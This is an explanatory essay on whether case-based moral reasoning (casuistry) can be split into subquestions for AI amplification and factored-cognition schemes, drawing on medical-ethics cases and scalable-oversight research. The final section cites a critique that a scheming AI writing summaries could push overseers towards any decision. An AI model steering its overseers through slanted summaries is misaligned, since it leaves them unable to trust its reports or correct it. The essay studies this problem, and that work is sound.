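# Casuistry and whether moral reasoning by analogy can be decomposed

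## What are casuistry and amplification, and why connect them?

Casuistry is moral reasoning that decides a new case by comparing it with settled cases. Confessors and theologians practised it in late medieval and early modern Europe, and a version of it returned in medical ethics in the 1980s. Amplification is a much newer idea from artificial intelligence research. It answers a hard question by dividing it among many copies of a weaker reasoner and combining their answers. The two have no shared history, but they are worth connecting because amplification runs into a difficulty when the hard question is moral.

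Amplification needs questions that can be divided into smaller ones. If moral verdicts followed from principles, the principles would provide a way to divide moral questions. A question about a promise, for example, would become whether someone made the promise, whether they broke it, and whether anything excused them. Particularists, a school of moral philosophers, deny that moral judgment depends on a stock of principles, and if they are right, nobody has principles to guide the division. Comparing cases seems to be a third method, between deducing a verdict and intuiting one. It seems to divide into finding a similar settled case, noting the similarities, and noting the differences, and each of these tasks can be described without mentioning a principle. It is far less obvious that separate people could do these tasks if each knew little beyond their own.

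### How amplification works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification as a way to train a model on tasks too big for any one person to do or even judge, such as setting economic policy. A person works with several copies of a model, X. Given a question, the person thinks of a subquestion that would help, a copy of X answers it, and the person thinks of another. After a fixed number of rounds, the person uses the copies' replies to answer the original question.

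To save human time, a second model learns to imitate the person's part, choosing subquestions and combining answers. The imitator and X then produce many question-and-answer pairs. X trains on these pairs until it can give in one step the kind of answer that the imitator and X together needed many steps to reach, and the cycle repeats with the improved X. At first X is no help because it answers at random. But the person can answer some easy questions alone, X learns to answer those, and the person can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder ones.

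Amp(X) is the team of one person and several copies of a model X. If training worked perfectly, it would end at a model for which X = Amp(X), meaning that the model alone already answers as well as the team built from it. Paul Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes it as a massive tree of humans consulting each other. In 2016, Christiano proposed HCH as the best way he then knew to define a person's enlightened judgment precisely. That large ambition is why ethics matters to the scheme. If a tree of people, each handling a fragment, cannot reach sound moral verdicts, then training a model to imitate the tree gives no reason to expect sound verdicts from the model.

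The research organisation Ought called the underlying bet factored cognition. In Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the term means breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Suppose you had fifteen minutes to answer a question and a hundred fast assistants exactly as able as you are, each with fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants of their own. Which questions would you still be unable to answer? Ought wanted contributions from people "who don't know the big picture", which makes the bet risky because a worker, the person or model that answers one subquestion, sees only what someone passes along.

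The 2018 experiments do not settle the question. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program divided the problems in place of a person. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. The team needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved problems. They said the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. Their reasons for optimism were an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals, and a worked example about choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The example divides usefulness, cost and risk into smaller questions. They add that combining the answers "requires making value judgments", so even in this founding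 example much of the moral reasoning happens at that step.

Work of this kind has continued through 2025 and 2026 with mixed results, mostly under the heading of scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI systems whose output they cannot check unaided. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a small model split each question into about nine subtasks and send those on which it had low confidence to lay volunteers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual search questions, but did not improve on spotting deception. Each result rests on about thirty questions at most, so the size of the gains means little. How the method failed on deception is more interesting. The model divided up what a conversation was about (gardening advice, in one instance) and never made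 a subtask of whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so no subtask addressed the original question.

Five months later, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that it "remains open" which tasks can usefully be divided. In their larger trial, human committees working through delegated subtasks correctly answered 21.8 per cent of the questions the model had got wrong, against 36.2 per cent for committees without help. But the model had usually filled in the subtask answers beforehand, so deference to the model may explain the drop just as well as division does.

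### Principles, and doubts about them

One might try to decompose moral reasoning using a famous list of principles from medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* is based on four: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. Beauchamp defines moral principles as "relatively general norms of conduct", and the approach, called principlism, gives none of the four priority in advance.

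Four principles could become four subquestions, each given to a different worker. In an example from John Arras's *Principles and Particularity* (1994), a doctor lies to a patient to lift his spirits and perhaps speed his recovery. The worker assigned autonomy would report that the lie wrongs the patient, and the worker assigned beneficence would report a point in its favour. The principles come without weights, so somebody has to look at the circumstances and decide which matters more. Principlists accept this and call it weighing and balancing.

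The pieces also require more judgment than they seem to. Two workers asked whether a treatment serves the "best interests" of a severely impaired newborn will give different answers if one thinks biological life is valuable in itself and the other counts only pleasure and pain. One physician told Arras that the method was "really objective, based on principles, just like a science". Arras disagrees because the method requires interpretation at every level, from what the principle means to what a patient's gestures mean.

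Particularists have a deeper complaint, at least in the version relevant here, which is that moral thought and judgment do not depend on a suitable stock of moral principles. Several views are called particularism, and Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, favoured this formulation for a time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). The main argument for it starts from the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it in some company, and a reason to keep quiet, or no reason either way, in other company. Philosophers dispute whether holism is true and whether, if true, it would rule out principles, since the variation might itself follow rules.

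This is an immediate problem for amplification, because a worker who learns only that the remark is funny cannot report that feature's polarity, meaning the direction in which it counts.

Holism casts doubt on whether reasons can be assessed separately, and another idea in the same literature casts doubt on whether they can then be combined by a rule. Selim Berker argues that particularists must also hold that no finite formula can take all the reasons in a situation, and whether each counts for or against, and return the verdict. He means this as a criticism, because he thinks it leaves them without a coherent notion of a reason. But if a particularist accepts the commitment and rejects the criticism, then even after workers had gathered a complete and correct list of reasons, someone would still need to judge which verdict those reasons support.

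### Casuistry, its fall and its return

The word "casuistry" comes from the Latin *casus*, a case. Case reasoning was at its height between about 1550 and 1650, especially among Jesuits, who used it when hearing confessions. The mathematician Blaise Pascal attacked it in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). He accused confessors of bending the method to soothe rich donors, who could sin, confess, give money and sin again. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned sixty-five propositions, most of them from casuists' writings. In the 1730s Viscount Bolingbroke wrote that casuistry "destroys, by distinctions and exceptions, all morality", and in everyday English the word still suggests a clever excuse.

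In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), the ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin tried to rescue casuistry, arguing that the method was sound but had been abused. They offered it to medical ethics as an alternative to applying general principles. The reasoner starts from a paradigm case, one whose verdict nobody seriously disputes, and works outwards by analogy. Part of the appeal came from an observation, retold in a review of the book, that members of a group "were largely in agreement about their specific practical recommendations" but disagreed as soon as they discussed principles. Arras finds the same pattern in individuals, who are surer that the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments were wrong than they are of any theory that explains why. If so, settled cases are firmer ground than principles, and people can reason from them without first settling on a moral theory.

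The revived method differs from the old one, however. Medieval casuists applied universal religious precepts to particular situations, whereas the "new casuistry", as *Getting Down to Cases* characterises it, gives cases priority over principles. Arras also points out that the historical casuists saw their job as applying principles from the Bible, ancient philosophy or international law to circumstances. The modern camps have since moved closer together. Beauchamp and Childress now let judgments about cases reshape their principles, and moderate casuists admit that principles guide them. A casuistry without principles would answer the particularist most directly, but it has the least historical precedent.

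### Two tests for division

Whether case comparison can be decomposed depends on two tests. The brief test is whether a worker can answer each subquestion from a short, self-contained brief. A brief that grows until it holds the whole case fails this test. The combination test is whether the answers can be combined into the verdict without someone rejudging the whole case.

In another of Arras's examples, the medical director of a reputable nursing home wants to study why residents with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat. The residents cannot give informed consent, and the paradigm of research without consent is the Nazi experiments. Some subquestions pass the brief test easily. For example, a worker could report from a paragraph of the research plan that the researchers would study and film the residents eating. But a worker asked whether the missing consent counts as heavily here as it did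 in the camps would want to know that the families have agreed, that an ethics committee is watching, and that the procedure is mild. By then the worker would have most of the facts of the case.

Failing the combination test would not rule out amplification as a way of training models. Christiano and colleagues require only that the subanswers help at all, and a team that does ten per cent better than one agent is still worth learning from. A person could read the workers' reports, then judge the nursing-home study afresh and somewhat better than without them. But the reply to the particularist would fail, because that person would be making the moral judgment without dividing it into parts.

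The combination test has a close relative in mathematics. In AI debate, two models argue over an answer so that a judge need only check a small part of the dispute. Two recent protocols, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), deal in "recursively decomposable" problems. In the later protocol, let L(x) be the correct yes-or-no answer to a question x. A fixed procedure M takes x, a list of subquestions y₁, …, y_q and a list of answers z₁, …, z_q. Whenever M accepts the division, it must satisfy

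M(x, y, z) = L(x) if zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i.

Under this condition, correct subanswers guarantee a correct answer. The combination test is stricter in one respect, because a casuist's combiner must not ignore the subanswers and decide the question from scratch. This condition alone allows M to do that, since M receives x itself. Some researchers no longer assume that tasks can be divided. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a method for tasks that are "not easily decomposable", in which specialists rule out wrong answers from within their own fields.

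Both tests also match problems that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute see in existing oversight schemes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that some subtasks will still need judgment on which experts disagree, and that current schemes cannot properly recombine answers whose errors are correlated. In safety research, their subject, ten papers that share one hidden assumption can be mistaken for ten independent pieces of evidence. The same mistake can happen in the nursing home case. Suppose one worker compares the places and reports that the home, unlike the camps, has a research review board. Another compares the circumstances and reports that an ethics committee approved the study. Both reports are true, but they may well describe the same safeguard, which a combiner who saw only the two reports would count twice.

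## How does a casuist get from a settled case to a verdict?

Before comparing the nursing-home study with the Nazi experiments, a casuist must choose those experiments as the standard and pick out the facts to compare. Jonsen and Toulmin's *The Abuse of Casuistry* is mainly a history and gives little instruction in either task. Jonsen supplied the instructions three years later in an article for hospital ethicists, "Casuistry as Methodology in Clinical Ethics" (1991). Tallmon's encyclopedia entry "Casuistry" (2001) quotes both works at length and explains the classical rhetoric that Jonsen drew on.

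In Jonsen and Toulmin's definition, the casuist uses "procedures of reasoning based on paradigms and analogies" to reach an expert opinion about whether someone has a particular obligation and how stringent it is. The opinion takes the form of a rule that holds with certainty only for typical people in typical circumstances, so the casuist's confidence in a verdict drops as the case gets stranger. Jonsen and Toulmin also argue that many parallel considerations support the verdict, "like strands to a rope", rather than a single chain of deductions. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to divide the work, since different people can work on different considerations, though somebody still has to combine them.

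### What a case contains

Jonsen pictures a case as having maxims at its centre and circumstances around them. The circumstances are who did what, to whom, where and when. The maxims are "brief rule-like sayings that give moral identity to the case", such as "do no harm" and "relieve suffering whenever possible". A case becomes a dilemma when its maxims conflict, as when a doctor's duty to do no harm clashes with a patient's decision to stop the treatment that is keeping him alive. Another of Tallmon's examples of a maxim is that patients ought to have autonomy in matters of treatment. That maxim is hard to distinguish from Beauchamp and Childress's principle of respect for autonomy, and critics have emphasised the resemblance.

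To find the maxims, the casuist works through a set of topics, which in classical rhetoric were standard headings under which a speaker looked for arguments. Jonsen gives four for clinical medicine: medical indications, patient preferences, quality of life, and context, meaning social and economic factors outside the patient. He developed them in the early 1980s with the physician Mark Siegler and the lawyer William Winslade, and came to believe that they bear on every clinical decision. Each topic leads to further questions. Under preferences, the casuist asks what the patient wants, then whether she understands her situation, then whether anyone is pressuring her, because her wishes carry little weight if she cannot understand.

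Clinicians now learn to use the headings as a routine. The University of Washington's *Bioethics Tools*, a teaching page for clinicians, sets them out as four boxes and compares filling them in to the history and physical examination that medical students learn. Filling in the boxes only requires listing, so a nurse could complete the one for preferences without holding any opinion about the verdict. But Jonsen adds that the topics differ in relevance from case to case, so the casuist must also weigh how much each box matters in the present case.

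### "It's Over, Debbie"

In January 1988 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a one-page anonymous essay, "It's Over, Debbie", which Jonsen discussed in his 1991 article. Stanford's *Second Paper Assignment*, a course handout, reprints it. A gynaecology resident, woken at night, goes to see a patient on an unfamiliar cancer ward. Debbie is twenty and dying of ovarian cancer, and an older woman is holding her hand. Her only words to the resident are "Let's get this over with." The resident has a nurse draw up 20 milligrams of morphine, tells the two women that it will let Debbie rest and that they should say goodbye, and injects it. Within four minutes Debbie's breathing slows, becomes irregular and stops.

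Jonsen calls the first stage of analysis morphology, a biological term for the study of form. The casuist sorts the circumstances of the case to find its central conflict. Under medical indications, Debbie's cancer had not responded to chemotherapy, she was receiving only supportive care, and she was vomiting, apparently because of an alcohol drip meant as a sedative. Under quality of life, she weighed 80 pounds, was fighting for breath, and had not eaten or slept for two days. The context includes the hour, the unfamiliar ward, and a doctor who had never met her. The essay mentions no call to her regular doctors. The evidence of her preferences is the five words she said to the doctor.

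Someone with no views about mercy killing could have compiled the list so far. The five words are harder to interpret. If they were a request to die, respect for the patient's wishes conflicts with the maxim against killing. If they were a plea for the night to end, her wishes don't support a lethal dose, and the only reason left for giving it is to relieve her suffering. Time's *Medicine*, a magazine report on the uproar that followed, describes an "exhausted plea" that the resident took literally. Someone filling in the preferences box can copy the words down, but to choose between the readings, that person needs to know about the sleeplessness and the vomiting, which belong in other boxes. It would also help to know whether she had ever said such a thing before. Tallmon makes the general point that "ascribing relevance, per se, is an act of phronesis," Aristotle's term for practical wisdom.

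The next step is taxonomy, in which the casuist orders cases from the clearest to the one in dispute. Tallmon traces Jonsen's term to the Greek *taxis*, the marshalling of soldiers in a battle line. Jonsen illustrates the method with the decision to forgo life support. The clearest case is a patient who is dead by brain criteria, since nobody has a duty to treat a dead body. Patients in a persistent vegetative state come next, followed by patients with diminished mental capacity. Everyone agrees about the first case, and disagreement grows further down the order.

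*Casuistry and Clinical Decision Making* (Rubeis and Steger, 2017) suggests the unprovoked killing of an innocent person as the paradigm for cases of assisted dying. A series of cases that includes Debbie's might start there, then move to a doctor who kills a dying patient without asking, then to Debbie, then to a doctor who gives a lethal dose to a patient he knows well and who has asked for it many times. A doctor who gives enough morphine to stop the pain, knowing that it may also shorten the patient's life, would come somewhere after them. Kathleen Nolan, a paediatrician and ethicist, told Time that several of her young cancer patients had died in this way, and that "There is no dishonor" in it.

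Putting these cases in order requires a moral view. Debbie's case differs from the repeated request in how clearly the patient asked. It differs from Nolan's cases in the doctor's intention, since the resident wanted a dose that was enough "to do the job". The casuist has to merge these two dimensions to place the cases on a single line. Someone who thinks consent matters most will put the repeated request nearest the permissible end, while someone who thinks intention matters most will put Nolan's patients there and may move the repeated request back towards murder.

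Jonsen named the last stage kinetics, after the physics of motion. The certainty of the paradigm passes to the cases near it, as a moving billiard ball sets another rolling. The paradigm of unprovoked killing creates a presumption that the resident acted wrongly, and the casuist asks whether the circumstances are weighty enough to defeat it. Debbie was suffering terribly and was going to die soon. But her request was unclear, the resident was a stranger, the decision took minutes, and other options remained. Doctors who spoke to Time said that morphine, properly used, could have kept her comfortable. The presumption therefore stands. If the resident had known her for months and she had asked every day, the same reasoning would give a much less certain answer.

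Jonsen allows that unprecedented circumstances may also turn a marginal case into a new paradigm. For example, the legal dispute over whether to disconnect Karen Quinlan's ventilator was new and bitterly contested in the 1970s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* now lists it among the paradigms for ending treatment.

Kinetics, although named after a branch of physics, is the least mechanical of the three stages. Jonsen has no formula for how much certainty passes from one case to the next. He leaves that judgment entirely to practical wisdom, which he describes as an appreciation of how paradigm relates to analogy, how maxim relates to circumstances, and which circumstances are "greater" and which "less". His stages therefore begin with listing and end with weighing, though the first also involves some weighing.

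### One paradigm or several

The comparison with unprovoked killing gives the resident a reason to put the syringe down, but it doesn't help the resident choose between a smaller dose, a call to Debbie's own doctor and an hour at her bedside. Rubeis and Steger find the same gap in the casuists' favourite parallel, which likens moral reasoning to clinical reasoning because doctors also match new cases to familiar ones. They argue that matching helps with diagnosis, at least when the symptoms are typical, but that choosing a treatment depends much more on weighing the benefits and risks of the alternatives.

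The bioethicist Carson Strong drew on his experience of clinical cases to develop a version of casuistry that does better here. While Jonsen compares the instant case with a single paradigm and a line of cases leading away from it, Strong compares it with two or more paradigms that point to different verdicts. The casuist lists the options, finds a case for each in which it would plainly be right, and asks which of those cases the instant case most resembles.

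Suppose a casuist is considering whether to override parents who refuse treatment for their child on religious grounds. In 1952 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a blood transfusion for the baby of Jehovah's Witnesses, who would probably have died or suffered brain damage without it. The casuist can use that case as the paradigm for overriding parents, and might use a painful experimental treatment with almost no chance of success as the paradigm for deferring to them. In 1983 a Tennessee appeal court heard the case of a twelve-year-old girl with a bone cancer called Ewing's sarcoma, whose father refused chemotherapy. She would die without treatment, which makes her case similar to the baby's and favours overriding her father. But chemotherapy is far harsher than a transfusion and much less certain to work, which brings her case closer to the other paradigm.

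The girl's case is nearer to the transfusion in one respect and further away in others, so somebody has to decide which respect matters most. Strong's method makes that decision easier to see, and it replaces the awkward question of how far from the paradigm is too far with the more manageable question of which paradigm is nearer. The awkward question doesn't go away entirely, because a case can be nearer to one paradigm than to another and still be far from both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives casuists two questions to ask of a new case: whether it is more like one paradigm or another, and whether even the better fit is close enough to justify confidence.

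### The commission that agreed

Jonsen and Toulmin's main evidence that people can reason well this way comes from the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Jonsen sat on and Toulmin worked for in the mid-1970s. Congress had asked the commission when publicly funded researchers should be allowed to experiment on people, including vulnerable groups such as children and prisoners. Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, describes eleven commissioners, five of them scientists and the rest lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. Onlookers expected a confusion of conflicting views, and one predicted that the commission would settle "matters of eternal principle" by six votes to five.

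The commissioners nearly always came close to agreement, even on quite detailed recommendations, and they never split into scientists against non-scientists. According to Toulmin, this lasted as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it in detail with clearer, easier ones. They began to disagree afterwards, when each asked which principles justified the result. The Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. The commissioners were surer of their shared judgment about, say, consent in research on five-year-olds than of any principle that might support it. Toulmin came to think of principles as corridors that connect a person's moral judgments to the rest of their beliefs, rather than as foundations.

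The story comes almost entirely from Toulmin. In *Principles, First or Last?*, a review of *The Abuse of Casuistry*, Gaffney complained that it is hard to tell from the book what really went on in the commission. He added that Jonsen and Toulmin give readers no reason to share their confidence that the consensus was correct. Benjamin (1995) points out in *The Value of Consensus* that agreement alone does not make a position right.

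Benjamin also suggests another explanation, that the commissioners reached an overlapping consensus, the philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement among people who reach one conclusion from different premises. Each commissioner may have reasoned from his or her own principles all along, and those principles happened to converge on how to treat five-year-olds. Toulmin's evidence is that the commissioners agreed about cases and disagreed about principles, which we would expect under either explanation. To decide between the explanations, we would have to know how the commissioners reached their judgments, and the reasons they gave afterwards are poor evidence of that.

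Committees have other motives to agree. Morris Abram, who chaired a later presidential commission on medical ethics, and the lawyer Susan Wolf wrote that such a body can only persuade, so it needs near unanimity to have any effect. Benjamin describes a British committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, that was deeply split over research on human embryos. It recommended allowing the research only up to fourteen days after fertilisation. Benjamin reads this as a compromise that members could support while keeping moral views that conflicted with it. The National Commission may not have compromised in this way, but agreement on a recommendation is weak evidence that the members saw the cases alike.

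The commission did publish principles, which is awkward for Toulmin. The National Academies describe its Belmont Report as developing the general moral principles on which its recommendations rested. Toulmin can reply that the principles came late and justified nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him the view that principles are a ribbon tied around decisions people have already made. Still, the comm

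issioners endorsed a common list of reasons, so their disagreement about why they agreed cannot have been total.

The commission's success suggests that people with different moral theories can compare whole cases and reach similar conclusions. It isn't evidence about whether the work can be divided, because all eleven commissioners sat through the same discussions and could look at any part of any case. Nobody tried giving each commissioner one feature of the research and combining the reports.

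### Five objections

In 1999, Strong considered five objections to casuistry. He held that all five fail against a method that uses several paradigms, and that four fail against Jonsen's method. Each objection appears below with the reply that seems most natural for a casuist.

1. Casuistry needs a uniformity of moral views that modern societies lack. The casuist can point to the National Commission, whose members needed to agree about the clear cases and not about religion.
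2. It cannot produce consensus on controversial issues. Often it cannot, but neither can its rivals. Toulmin's example is abortion, where arguing from an unqualified right to life or an unqualified right to choose has led to deadlock.
3. It cannot examine intuitions critically. In fact comparison puts them under some pressure, since anyone who judges two similar cases differently has to find a relevant difference or give up one of the judgments.
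4. It gives different conclusions when the casuist starts from different paradigms. If the starting point for Debbie is unprovoked killing, the resident has a presumption to overcome. If it is a doctor easing a patient's last hours, the presumption favours the resident. Strong's answer is to put both on the table.
5. It cannot state the grounds of its conclusions. But a casuist can name the respects in which the instant case is closer to one paradigm than to another, and those are grounds of a sort.

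The objection that Strong thinks succeeds against Jonsen is presumably the one about alternative paradigms, because his own method most obviously addresses that one, though only partly. A casuist who considers two paradigms relies less on the first one that comes to mind, but someone still has to choose the two, and Arras argues that this choice already depends on norms about what is relevant.

The reply about uniformity is weaker than it seems. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* accepts that casuistry depends on practical wisdom, which involves attention to the goods at stake in a case as well as to its details. It concludes that people who disagree about the goods are unlikely to reach agreement by looking harder at the details. The commissioners presumably all cared about protecting children from harm. Two people who disagree about whether an embryo has any moral standing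 have no such common ground, and it is hard to see which paradigm of embryo research they could both start from.

### Does casuistry only repeat convention?

If paradigms are the cases nobody disputes, casuists seem bound to carry on with whatever their society already believes. Section one's doctor, who lies to cheer up a patient, is a good test. Today most American bioethicists would call the lie wrong, but Arras notes that respect for autonomy prevailed over medical paternalism only after a long struggle. A casuist working before that struggle might well have found the kindly lie among the settled cases, and reasoned outwards from it to other kindly lies. (Where settled cases come from, and whose biases they carry, is a large question of its own.)

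Norbert Paulo replied to this charge in 2015 by drawing on an old comparison between casuistry and the common law. Common-law judges generally have to follow precedent, and Paulo thinks casuists generally have to be faithful to their paradigms. But a judge can distinguish a precedent, declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. A court with enough authority can also overrule a precedent, declaring that it should no longer be followed. Paulo argues that casuists can do much the same with paradigms, and so need not be as conservative as their critics suppose.

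The history offers some support. Gaffney thought the best historical parts of *The Abuse of Casuistry* were those on how casuists modified moral views about usury, equivocation and killing to avenge an insult. On usury, they did this by distinguishing between cases. The clear case of wrongdoing was a lender who profits from a neighbour's need. Casuists came to accept that a merchant who lends money he would otherwise have put into trade gives up a profit, and may ask for compensation. This let them permit a growing share of ordinary commerce while still condemning the greedy lender. But the same method can be used to escape good rules as well as outdated ones, and Pascal complained that casuists were too lax, not that they were too conventional.

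Distinguishing is little use against the kindly lie, because it limits the bad paradigm's reach but leaves it in place. The casuist has to overrule the paradigm, and other settled cases can supply the grounds. Most people already thought it wrong for a lawyer to deceive clients about their prospects, even for their own good, so a casuist could ask what makes a doctor different. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that casuistry merely follows convention, as long as the errors are scattered. When a society's paradigms are wrong in the same direction, as they may have been about the authority of professionals generally, the neighbouring cases will support the mistake. Courts also have recognised power to overrule, whereas a casuist who rejects a paradigm has to persuade everyone else to stop using it.

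### How different is it from principlism?

In the 1990s the philosopher Tom Tomlinson argued that casuistry, including Jonsen's version, delivers less than its advocates suppose and shares some weaknesses with the principle-based methods it was meant to replace. In Debbie's case, a critic could accept every entry in the four boxes and the whole line of cases, but still conclude that the resident was right because she thinks extreme suffering counts for more than an unclear request. She and Jonsen could each accuse the other of lacking practical wisdom, but nothing in the boxes or the line of cases would settle their disagreement. Principlists have the same problem when autonomy and beneficence conflict.

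The two methods have other things in common. Rubeis and Steger observe that casuists count principles and rules among the circumstances of a case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Jonsen's later work describes a paradigm as a case to which a principle applies most clearly and powerfully, and holds that principles guide analogies. Some principlists now favour specification, in which an abstract principle gradually acquires exceptions and conditions until it fits the case. Arras's example is a right to make reproductive choices that acquires exceptions for compromised rationality and for severe, irreversible harm. A casuist would arrive at the same exceptions by distinguishing one case after another. Arras doubts that specification removes the need to balance, because somebody has to decide which exceptions to include, and the same doubt applies to the casuist's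 distinctions.

Jonsen and Toulmin still differ on the role of principles. Jonsen's casuist can explain that Debbie's ambiguous words matter because doctors ought to respect what patients want. That explanation appeals to something very like a principle, so a particularist will not accept it as an alternative to principles. Toulmin's casuist can do without the appeal, because on Toulmin's view principles are only reminders of what mattered in past decisions. But that casuist still has to see that the ambiguity of Debbie's words matters and that the name of the ward, 3 North, does not, and has no general statement to offer anyone who fails to see this.

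## What would case comparison look like as a tree of subquestions?

The nearest thing to a published decomposition of casuistry is a procedure by Carson Strong, the bioethicist who compares a case with several paradigms at once. It dates from 1988, long before anyone was thinking about amplification. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, set it out in five steps:

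1. Identify the middle-level principles, and the duties attached to people's roles, that bear on the situation.
2. Identify the courses of action that someone could take.
3. Identify the factors, meaning the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. Looking at other cases of the same type helps.
4. For each option, find a real or hypothetical paradigm in which that option would be justifiable, and name the principle that would justify it.
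5. Compare the case with the paradigms and determine which is closest, going by the factors present.

Strong wrote for a single ethicist who knows the whole case. He also relies on principles at the first and fourth steps, which a particularist would refuse to do. The tree below leaves out the principles and divides the remaining work among separate workers. It is an illustration that nobody has run.

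*Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* argues that applied ethics needs specification (refining a principle until it fits the case) or a closely related method to find the facts that matter. If the tree leaves out principles, workers will have to find those facts by judgment.

### Workspaces, pointers and questions about questions

The tools for building such a tree come from a talk that Ought gave in May 2018. The basic unit is the workspace, which holds one question and one person working on it. That person can reply or ask subquestions, each of which goes to a different person in another workspace. Workers know only what is in their question and what their own subquestions bring back. Each has a short time limit, such as 15 minutes, and a budget to divide among subquestions so that the tree doesn't grow forever. These restrictions are meant to keep anyone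 from building up a private understanding of the problem, so that an outsider can inspect all the reasoning.

If workers could send each other only plain text, a question like "Why did the protagonist crash the car in book X?" would have to contain the whole book, and nobody could answer it. Ought instead uses pointers, which are references inside a message to a larger document that a worker can open or pass on. A nursing home's research plan could be passed through the whole tree without anyone reading all of it. Pointers make a worker's brief shorter, but the worker has no less to read if the question requires opening the entire plan, and 15 minutes is not long to read one.

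Workers can also ask how to divide a problem. One subquestion might be "What approach should we take to this?", and the next might ask for the result of applying that approach. Ought uses the term "recipe" for a description of how to break down a task. So the worker at the top of the tree doesn't need to know anything about casuistry, as long as someone lower down can supply the recipe.

### The nursing-home study, divided

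Arras compares the nursing-home study of residents who refuse to eat with the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments under four headings:

- **Who:** an enslaved ethnic population, or patients with Alzheimer's disease.
- **What:** lethal exposure to cold, or studying and filming people as they eat.
- **Where:** a death camp, or a regulated nursing home with a competent research review board.
- **When:** between capture and execution, or after the loss of capacity, with the family's consent and an ethics committee's approval and continuing oversight.

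Arras writes that, on the casuist's view, the study might be so far from the paradigm that it deserves approval even without the patients' consent. But a study can be unlike a Nazi experiment and still be wrong, so the tree needs a second paradigm, of research that is plainly permissible. Strong allows hypothetical paradigms, so suppose a children's clinic wants to know why some toddlers refuse food. The parents agree, a review board approves, and researchers film the toddlers at ordinary meals while the children's own doctors go on treating them.

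The subquestions might then run as follows.

| Step | Subquestion | What the worker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the case | "Summarise this proposal in 200 words for someone who must decide whether it is ethical." | A pointer to the research plan |
| Retrieve paradigms | "Is this settled case worth comparing with the new one?" (one worker for each settled case) | The summary and one settled case |
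| List features | "Who are the subjects, and who agreed to their taking part?" "What will the researchers do to them?" "Where, and under whose supervision?" "At what point in the subjects' lives?" (one worker for each question and case) | The part of the plan, or of a paradigm's record, that deals with the question |
| Judge relevance | "In both cases the subjects did not consent. Is that a reason to judge the cases alike?" "These researchers film meals, and those exposed prisoners to lethal cold. Does the difference matter, and which way does it count?" | One similarity or difference, in a sentence or two |
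| Compare | "Is the new study nearer to the hypothermia experiments or to the toddler study? Is it near enough to rely on?" | The reports on relevance |
| Return a verdict | "Write up the decision and the reasons for it." | The comparison and the reports |

On an ordinary run this works rather well. The workers who judge relevance report that the missing consent counts against the study, that the families' agreement partly makes up for it, and that filming is harmless. One may add that the residents, unlike toddlers, once had views about being filmed. The comparing worker sees that almost every difference between the study and the camps also makes the study more like the clinic, so the tree's final answer is to approve the study on condition that the families agree and the committee keeps monitoring it. No worker had to do any difficult weighing, because nearly all the reports supported the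 same answer.

Now suppose that, according to page 31 of the plan, staff will not help or coax residents at meals during the study, to avoid disturbing the results. The summary omits this. The worker who judges the filming still reports that it is harmless, although the researchers would be watching helpless people go hungry. The Tuskegee syphilis study, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the standard cases in research ethics, is now a much better paradigm. In that study, American researchers observed the course of syphilis in Black men and withheld treatment. But the worker with the Tuskegee case has seen only the summary, and finds little resemblance to an approved study of mealtimes. The tree therefore ends in approval of a terrible study, even though everyone after the summariser answered their own question sensibly.

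### The four suspect steps

Listing features and writing up the verdict do fairly well on both tests. A worker can read the relevant pages to find out who signed the consent forms, and the last worker only has to report a decision someone else has made. The other four steps are suspect, and the failure over page 31 involves all four.

The first is describing the case. Arras warns that facts "do not come neatly labelled", and his own example shows this. He introduces the study as one of causes and treatment, but under "what" he mentions only studying and filming. A worker given only the four headings would not learn that the residents might undergo some treatment.

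Arras demonstrates this more fully by describing one hospital patient in two ways. In the short description, an HIV-positive drug user with drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps leaving his room, and the staff ask whether they may lock him in. The long one adds that the room was very cold, that the hospital had promised him a television and telephone but connected neither, and that staff took away his clothes and then handcuffed his hands and feet to the bed. He refused one of his drugs when it was given as a painful injection but accepted it through a drip. The short description suggests a comparison with quarantine cases, and the long one also suggests a comparison with cases of neglect. Arras thinks that doctors and nurses on the ward would probably have produced something like the short one.

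Pointers help here because any later worker could open the patient's file, but the worker must first suspect that something is missing. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's scheme, argues that whoever writes the summaries can push the person at the top towards any decision. The critique is about scheming AI systems, but in the nursing-home tree an honest summariser in a hurry does the same damage.

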